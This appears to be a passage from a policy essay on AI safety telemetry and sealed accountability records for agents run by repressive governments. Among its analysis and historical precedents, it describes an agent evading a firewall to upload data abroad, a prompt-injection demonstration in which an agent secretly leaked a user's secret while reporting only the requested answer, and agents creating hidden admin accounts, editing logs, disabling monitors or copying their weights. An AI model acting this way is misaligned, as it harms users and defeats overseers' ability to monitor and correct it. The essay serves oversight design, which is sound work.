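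A number plate with three letters and three digits has only 17,576,000 possible values, so without the random number r, anyone could compute all the fingerprints on a laptop and see which one matched. If the ministry commits to each field separately, it can later reveal the network destination and keep the prompt secret. The method is old and takes little computing power. Recent proposals such as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) make AI agents' audit trails tamper-evident in a similar way, by anchoring them on a blockchain.

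But the ministry can refuse to open a commitment, or destroy the entry. Splitting a key deals with this, provided that an encrypted copy of the record is somewhere the ministry can't delete it. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each key holder gets one other point on the line. Suppose the key is 42 and the line is y = 42 + 17x. A judge gets the point (1, 59), the ministry (2, 76) and the safety body (3, 93). Any two of them can draw the line and find 42. One of them alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a different arithmetic, and curves if more than two holders have to agree.)

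Mathematics can't determine who should hold the shares. If opening the record requires the ministry's share, the ministry can still refuse to provide it. If the judge and the safety body can open the record together without the ministry, the ruler has to trust the judge to refuse requests, and the safety body has to believe that a judge in a repressive state would dare to approve one.

### Proving a statement without showing the log

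A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The ministry might prove that the log with a certain fingerprint contains exactly three connections to servers outside the permitted list, without revealing the list, the servers or anything else in the log.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) consider full zero-knowledge auditing most suitable for checks that an auditor requests on demand (*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*). It would therefore suit investigating an alert better than constant monitoring. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes proofs about messages between AI agents that don't expose the content. According to *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), these proofs cover facts such as the messages' format, the number of each type and how much text the agents used. Proofs about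 what a model computed take far longer to produce, and nobody can yet state "the agent did what the official meant" precisely enough to prove it.

All these proofs also depend on the log. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* calls this the source-integrity gap. If the ministry removed the fourth connection before committing to the log, the proof that there were three connections would still be valid.

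### An agent contacts a server it shouldn't

Suppose an interior ministry uses an AI agent to summarise crime reports. The agent may contact 14 servers, all of them inside the government. One night it tries three times to reach a file-storage service abroad. The firewall blocks the first two attempts, and the third gets through by another route. The outside safety body receives this message:

| Field | Content |
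|---|---|
| Message number | 2,214 |
| Model | Fingerprint of the build |
| Alert | Contact with a server outside the permitted list |
| Attempts | Three, of which one succeeded |
| Kind of server | Public file storage |
| Data sent | 1 to 10 megabytes |
| Commitments | Separate codes for the prompt, the documents the agent read, its reasoning, the server's address and the permitted list |
| Certificate | The agreed checking program produced this message |

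If the log is genuine, the safety body knows that the agent broke a technical limit, persisted after two refusals, and sent data out of the country, but it doesn't know why. An official may have told the agent to upload the files, perhaps for a good reason that nobody had added to the list. A crime report may have contained hidden instructions, like the email in the EchoLeak case. Or the agent may have acted on its own initiative.

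The safety body should first ask the ministry to suspend the agent and cancel its credentials, because the data may still be leaving. It needs no information to make this request.

The supplier can then check reports from other operators. Suppose 38 operators run the same build, and nine report a similar attempt in the same week. The nine are unlikely to have all given the same order, so the fault probably lies in the build, and the supplier can start testing it without seeing anyone's prompt. The best argument for telemetry without an accountability record is that it can reveal a fault that appears in many places even if no operator discloses what it was doing.

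If nobody else reports anything similar, the cause is probably local and the safety body has to ask for more. It would be sensible to begin with what reveals least:

1. The ministry opens the commitments to the server's address and the permitted list, which shows that nobody changed the list afterwards.
2. The agreed program checks, inside secure hardware, whether any document the agent read contained instructions to contact the server, and answers yes or no.
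3. The program answers the same question about the prompt.
4. Someone whom both sides trust reads the prompt and the reasoning.

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated something close to the second step with artificial data. A user told an agent a secret and asked it not to reveal the secret to anyone outside. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. A web page the agent fetched contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address without mentioning it, and the agent complied. Its answer contained only the opening hours, but the user could see in the log that the secret had been sent. An investigating agent inside the secure hardware then read the saved messages and reported the malicious instruction as the cause, without revealing the secret to the company that ran the service.

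In that demonstration the user was the victim and wanted the truth to come out. A ministry may not want that, especially at the third step. It can safely answer "no", which clears its officials, but even a bare "yes" reveals part of the accountability record, because it shows that someone in the ministry ordered a transfer to a foreign server. The ministry therefore has most reason to refuse the question when the answer would embarrass it, so a refusal will make the safety body suspect a "yes". A government could avoid giving that impression by refusing all such questions on principle, but that would leave most of its serious alerts unexplained.

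### Limits that exist only in the order

The permitted list in this example is a technical rule that software can check. The police agent in the earlier example was limited by the detective's instruction to use "nothing else". If the agent's settings had allowed it to use the phone-location portal, the telemetry would have shown one more permitted database search, and the safety body would have had no reason to ask about it. Separation therefore leaves some alerts unexplained and misses any misbehaviour that stays within the software's permissions.

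OpenAI similarly argues that the broader context is increasingly important for ensuring that agents stay within their intended authority. Its automated reviewers therefore read customers' prompts, even though its staff don't. A ministry could accept the same arrangement, in which a model inside its network compares each order with what the agent did. The safety body would then depend on that model's judgement and could not check it.

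One partial solution is to list acts that an agent may never perform, even under orders. These might include editing its own logs, disabling a monitor, creating hidden administrator accounts on its operator's systems, or copying its own parameters to another network. When OpenAI's agents created such accounts, an investigator would not have needed to see the prompt to know that something had gone wrong. The list would cover many of the acts most relevant to loss of control without revealing whom the ministry is watching. It would not cover attacks on other people's computers, because an intelligence service might well order one.

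### What the totals give away

Suppose a ministry's model normally refuses about 40 requests a day, but refuses 900 a day in the week before an election. Searches triple, and most happen at night. The telemetry contains no names, but anyone who reads it can guess that a crackdown has begun. Tamkin and colleagues mention that Clio's totals can similarly reveal sensitive facts about a community without identifying any member of it. Clio doesn't support analysis by region, partly to protect privacy, but telemetry from a provincial police force would show the force's location by default.

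That leak might be good for the people facing the crackdown, but it gives the government a reason to refuse the telemetry, or to switch it off in the weeks when it uses the model most.

The safety body can make the totals less revealing, but only by making them less useful. It could accept weekly figures, but an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face would be over long before they arrived. It could let the ministry add noise, with the consequences for rare events described above, or let several police forces combine their figures. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a system that reveals only such aggregates, but the safety body would then see that one of 12 forces had a problem without knowing which one to call. A reasonable compromise might be to send urgent alerts immediately, because they should be rare, and to delay the routine counts and make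 them less precise.

### An excuse for every alarm

A government can answer any alert by claiming that the model's behaviour was part of an authorised operation whose details are secret. The claim will sometimes be true, and the safety body can't tell when.

The ministry could make the excuse harder to invent afterwards by committing to each secret authorisation before the operation starts. After an alarm, it would have to open a commitment with an earlier date. A cynical ministry would then commit in advance to an authorisation for any server at any time. The safety body could demand proof that each authorisation covers only a few servers and that a real official approved it, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats such proofs as a subject for further research. Proving that a legitimate person approved an action, without revealing who, is especially difficult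 when one agent has passed the task to another.

For now, other operators' alerts are a better check. If agents with the same build contact the same kind of server in nine countries in one week, it's hard to believe that all nine governments authorised it. The safety body can't make this comparison when only one ministry reports an incident.

The excuse also incriminates the ministry when there is a victim. If the agent has broken into a foreign hospital's computers, a ministry that calls this an authorised operation has admitted to attacking a hospital. It would do better to blame the model, and then it would need the prompt to prove that nobody had given the order.

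## Whether a repressive government would accept safety-only records, and whether to offer them

A ruler can't use safety telemetry to find out which of his officers is selling phone records. If he keeps only the telemetry, the value of control (B) in the earlier inequality, B + q·d·h > C + p·L, falls from 3 to 0. That leaves q·d·h, the value to him of evidence of model misbehaviour, at 0.6 units a year. Here p is the yearly chance that someone discovers what his officials did through the telemetry, and his loss if that happens (L) stays at 50. The numbers are still made up.

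| Yearly cost (C) | Chance of a leak (p) | C + p·L | Ruler's choice, with a benefit of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.00 | Refuses |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.25 | Refuses |
| 0.2 | 2% | 1.20 | Refuses |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.45 | Accepts |

If the ruler pays the full cost of 1 unit, he refuses even when nothing can leak. If someone else pays four fifths of it, he accepts as long as the yearly chance of a leak stays below 0.8%. Separating the two kinds of record therefore persuades him only if the risk of leaks is low and someone else pays most of the cost. Even then he gains only 0.15 units a year, so a supplier or foreign government might also have to offer him something, such as free repairs for faulty models.

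No repressive government appears to have accepted this bargain for its AI systems. Outside AI, however, governments of every kind have disclosed some information for the sake of shared safety and withheld the rest, as in the cases below.

| Subject | What states share | What they protect | Where the bargain fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air crashes | Facts and causes | Some recordings, names, the question of blame | More than a third of reports fall short of the rules |
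| Nuclear warheads | Proof that a warhead is genuine | Its design | No treaty has put it into practice |
| Disease outbreaks | Cases on their own territory | Until 2007, a veto over publication | Governments report late or not at all |
| Other states' nuclear programmes | Intelligence findings | Sources and methods | States hold back if they expect leaks |

### Air crashes and a missing report

Annex 13 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, governs crash investigations. Their sole purpose is to prevent accidents, and they do not assign blame or liability, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. A country whose citizens died can send an expert, who may visit the site, see the facts the investigating state releases and receive the final report.

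Aviation took decades to separate safety from blame. The 2010 edition of *Annex 13*, published by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, lists the amendments. The 1975 amendment gave some investigation records a privileged status, the 1994 amendment separated investigations from proceedings over blame, and the 2010 amendment was meant to keep the names of the people involved from the public.

Still, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that states had completed only 63% of reports on investigations between 2019 and 2023 as the convention requires. The rate was highest, at 81%, in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries that includes Russia, compared with 75% in Europe and 19% in Africa. Repressive governments can evidently keep this kind of bargain, at least for ordinary accidents, and a lack of resources may matter more than the type of regime.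 IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA's *Driving Safety*, a 2025 paper from airline, manufacturer and pilot groups, attributes missing reports mainly to a shortage of money and expertise. It also warns of conflicts of interest where investigators answer to a ministry. IATA thinks one can infer political reasons in some cases, according to the Oman Observer's *IATA calls for timely accident reports to boost aviation safety*.

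The crash of China Eastern flight 5735, which killed all 132 people on board in 2022, is probably one of those cases. China has still not released a final report, citing national security, according to Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026). But the plane and its engines were American-made, so the US National Transportation Safety Board had joined the investigation. In 2026 the board released data from the flight recorder in response to a public records request. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026) reports that the data indicate someone cut off the fuel to both engines at 29,000 feet, and suggest a struggle in the cockpit.

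China withheld its report, but evidence from the investigation was released under another country's law. A ministry that sends telemetry to a safety body abroad runs the same risk, however good the encryption is. To keep p low, the host country might have to exempt the telemetry from public records requests, and journalists there would have good reason to object.

In March 2026 ICAO adopted new standards to stop conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations (ICAO, 2026). A state may hand the inquiry to another state or a regional organisation, or invite observers, but ICAO lists these as options. The changes apply only from November 2028.

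### Warheads that inspectors may not look into

Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of the same problem. They need to be confident that an object is a real warhead without learning anything about its design. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, past arms negotiators mostly avoided the issue by focusing on bombers, submarines and missiles, partly because checking the warheads might expose classified information.

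The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead and shows the inspector only whether it passed. The device still holds the secret measurement, so the host worries that the inspector could snoop on it, and the inspector worries that the host could tamper with the device. Glaser, Barak and Goldston add in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such devices are hard to certify and may lower confidence in a treaty.

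*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* proposes an alternative that never measures the secret. Neutrons pass through the warhead and leave marks in detectors behind it. Suppose a genuine warhead would leave 300 marks in one detector and 550 in another. Before the test, the host secretly puts 700 marks in the first and 450 in the second. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector then finds 1,000 in each and learns only that it matches. A fake that let too many neutrons through would push the count above 1,000. To stop the host from preparing detectors to suit a fake, the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind which warhead, including one that both sides already accept as genuine.

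Glaser, Barak and Goldston acknowledged in a later paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, that they still had to demonstrate a practical system. For AI telemetry, this precedent shows that a clever method does not produce an agreement by itself. Warheads are also easier to verify than AI logs in one respect, because inspectors can compare a warhead with a known genuine one, whereas nobody has a reference copy of an accurate log.

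### Outbreaks that governments hid

Disease reporting is the closest parallel to AI telemetry, because both require a government to report trouble at home that could spread abroad. On 27 November 2002 an internet monitoring system alerted the World Health Organization (WHO) to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China. The Chinese government dismissed the WHO's request for more information. At the time the WHO could not warn other countries without the consent of the country concerned. It issued its first global alert about the disease, SARS, on 12 March 2003, according to Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*.

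*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* gives fear of lost trade as one reason for the silence. Such fears are realistic. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers against the WHO's advice (Worsnop 2016, *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*). *Concealing Disease*, which examines outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014, finds that both unwillingness and inability to report contributed to delays. Local officials hide outbreaks too. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, an epidemiologist describes a tourist town that did not want to declare a cholera outbreak.

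Meningitis reporting in Africa suggests how much incentives matter. After an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca in 1987, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford, and governments may have feared that reporting cases would make their citizens a target. From 1996, reporting an outbreak could instead bring subsidised vaccines. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied 54 countries. Compared with the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any cases fell by a further 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rules, then rose by about 6 points a year once subsidised vaccines were available. Neither change applied to measles, and measles reports showed no similar pattern.

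The drop was largest in countries with few past cases, which could more plausibly claim to have none. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that the data can't prove causation. The decline is also less certain than the rise when they use measles as the comparison.

A reform that took effect in June 2007 let the WHO share information about serious outbreaks even when the country concerned did not cooperate. Ge explains the effect with a model in which other countries answer a report with help, a travel ban or both. They give more help to countries they have close ties with, and they ban isolated ones more readily. To use illustrative values, suppose an outbreak does 1 unit of damage if nobody helps. A well-connected country that reports it might get help worth 0.95 and a ban that does 0.1 units of damage, so it loses only 0.15. An isolated country might get help worth 0.55 and a ban that does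 0.9 units of damage. It loses 1.35 by reporting and 1 by staying silent, so it stays silent. Once the WHO can publish anyway, silence no longer prevents the ban, and the isolated country may as well report. Ge found that reporting increased among countries politically distant from the United States and its allies, though not among those distant from China or Russia.

A safety body could copy both remedies. It could respond to an alert by sending a technician and a repaired model, as the vaccine scheme sent vaccines. It could also look for misbehaviour through other channels, such as victims' logs and reports from other operators of the same build. Those channels reveal little about a model on a closed network, so there the body would depend on the ministry wanting help enough to report problems. If other governments respond to the first honest alert by cutting the country off from chips,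 the ministry will probably not send another.

### International bodies that keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states are more willing to share sensitive information with a body that can protect it. They studied the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for secret nuclear programmes. A government that has spotted one may keep quiet because publishing the evidence would reveal its sources and methods. Carnegie and Carson found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, members shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The arrangement also gave the states that supplied the intelligence quiet influence over the agency and conflicted with the agency's commitment to openness.

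This supports giving telemetry to an international body with strong secrecy rules instead of to a rival state. But the governments in that study were sharing information about others, and a ministry's telemetry is information about itself, so good secrecy lowers p without giving the ministry a reason to share it.

Publicity can also do harm. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations of international rules can weaken those rules, because governments learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by those who cheat. Enforcers who understand this publicise violations selectively. A safety body that announced every alert might likewise persuade governments that everyone else's models were out of control and that restraint was pointless. But if it announced none, it might hide a danger from the people at risk.

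### A model that serves someone else

A ruler has selfish reasons to want warnings about his own AI. His power depends on armed people obeying him, and soldiers who refused to fire on crowds have ended several regimes. AI agents could reduce that dependence, but copies of one model share the same faults, so they could all disobey at once, which human officers rarely do. Someone may also have trained the model to obey someone else, such as a rival in the security service or a foreign government, and a ruler who fears a coup should want to know that.

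How much the ruler wants to know depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose the danger is ten years away and he has a 10% chance of losing power each year. He has only a 35% chance of still being in office by then, so the benefit of 0.6 shrinks to 0.21 and he refuses even the offer with the smaller downside. But an insecure ruler also has more rivals, and a model that secretly works for one of them threatens him this year. Expecting a short tenure therefore weakens his concern about distant loss of control more than his concern about disloyal models. Telemetry, however, is poor at catching a disloyal model that stays within its permissions.

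He also has to trust the software that produces the alerts, and foreign monitoring has served as cover for spying before. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser 2018) describes a detector for nuclear inspections built around the 6502, a 1970s processor, with its secrets stored on punched cards. Nobody who designed a chip that long ago could have planned a hidden switch for this use. A simple program that counts forbidden connections might run on such a machine, but a model that reads an agent's reasoning could not. A large state could write its own monitoring software and share only the alerts, but outsiders would then have less reason to believe them.

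Finally, the ruler may doubt that the danger is real. If he puts the yearly chance of serious misbehaviour at 2% instead of 5%, the benefit falls to 0.24. He may also dismiss the attack on Hugging Face as one American company's carelessness. A safety body could answer this doubt by letting the ministry run the alert program for six months without sending anything abroad. If the program found agents trying to get around their limits, he would have evidence from his own system.

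### The case against helping a secret police

Even if an interior ministry that tracks dissidents accepts the offer, there are objections to making it. The first is that a safer tool may be a better tool of repression. If a police AI agent keeps sending watch lists to outside servers, the ministry may stop using it. If a safety body fixes the fault, the ministry can keep using the agent, perhaps with more confidence and to track more people. That could leave the dissidents worse off than if their government had been afraid to use it.

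Cooperating with a repressive government on safety also lends approval to its use of AI. A ministry could cite its membership of an international safety scheme when the press asks about surveillance, and a supplier could use the scheme to justify selling AI to the ministry. Most people who hear that a police system has "passed a safety review" would not realise that the reviewers never saw what the police asked it to do.

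There is also a risk that safety-only records will become the accepted standard. Lenders have often rewarded governments for appearing to reform their finances, and telemetry would be an equally convenient way to appear accountable. A police force in a democracy could then ask why it has to keep prompts when an international body doesn't require them. Aviation is only a partly reassuring precedent, because Annex 13 keeps crash investigations separate from proceedings over blame, but courts can still hold those proceedings. In a state where no court will try a minister, the same separation would leave only the safety investigation.

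### The case for protecting people who had no choice

A misbehaving model may harm people who have nothing to do with the regime's decisions, such as patients in a foreign hospital that an army's agent breaks into. The regime's own victims are exposed too, because the agent can reach databases that hold their addresses, contacts and movements. A dissident whom the police already watch is worse off if an agent also publishes her file or adds her sister to an arrest list. Without any record of what the agent did, nobody can warn either group.

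Refusing to help would not usually stop the surveillance either, because the ministry can run an open-weight model without outside monitoring. Without telemetry, there would often be no outside record, since a ruler like the one in the made-up example would not have kept a complete audit trail.

That argument fails where outsiders could get more than safety-only records. A government that needs American chips for a huge data centre might accept real accountability if the exporter insisted, and offering to settle for less would waste that leverage. The offer makes most sense for governments and agencies that nobody can push further, such as great powers and police forces that run small models on their own hardware, though some of them also have the least reason to accept it.

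What the safety body helps with also matters. Telling a ministry that its agent has edited its own logs or copied itself to another network does little to improve face recognition. Helping the ministry reduce false matches would spare some innocent people, but it would also make protesters easier to find. A defensible offer would therefore cover the acts most relevant to loss of control and exclude help with accuracy. The safety body would issue no public certificate and would promise from the start to warn foreign victims. These limits don't fully answer the first objection, because a ministry that no longer fears its agent may still use it more.

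The safety body's staff would also have to decide what to do if the telemetry suggested a crackdown. Going public would probably drive this ministry and others out of the scheme, but staying silent would mean keeping a secret for the people making the arrests. The staff could at least set a rule before the scheme begins, so that officials and analysts know what to expect.

### Records that a later court could open

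One compromise is to give investigators the telemetry immediately but seal the accountability record until a court opens it, perhaps after a change of government. Encrypted copies of the record would be kept abroad, with the key split among independent people. Victims would then have some hope of learning what the sealed record contains.

A seal doesn't make a ruler willing to record his own orders. In the earlier selective-logging example, recording them cost him 0.5 units a year and brought 0.3 units of safety benefit, so he would leave them out even if the seal were perfect. If someone else paid the whole cost, he would include them only if the yearly chance of exposure stayed below about 0.7%, because he would lose 45 units if they were exposed. At that limit, the chance that anyone reads them within 20 years is roughly one in eight. That gives victims little assurance, though more than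 if the orders were never recorded.

The prospect of a later trial gives a ruler another reason to stay in power. Opening each record on a fixed date, such as 25 years after it was made, would weaken that reason because leaving office would not bring the date forward. But many victims would die before the records were opened.

A government might more readily accept sealed records if there were tighter limits on opening them. The parties could agree that a judge from a third country may open only the entries for an incident that harmed people abroad, and only to find out whether an official had ordered it. The hospital's patients could then learn whether the harm was ordered, and a ministry whose AI agent had acted on its own could show that it hadn't ordered it. The agreement wouldn't help the dissidents in the government's databases unless it also covered harm to them, and a repressive government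 would be more likely to reject that clause than any other.
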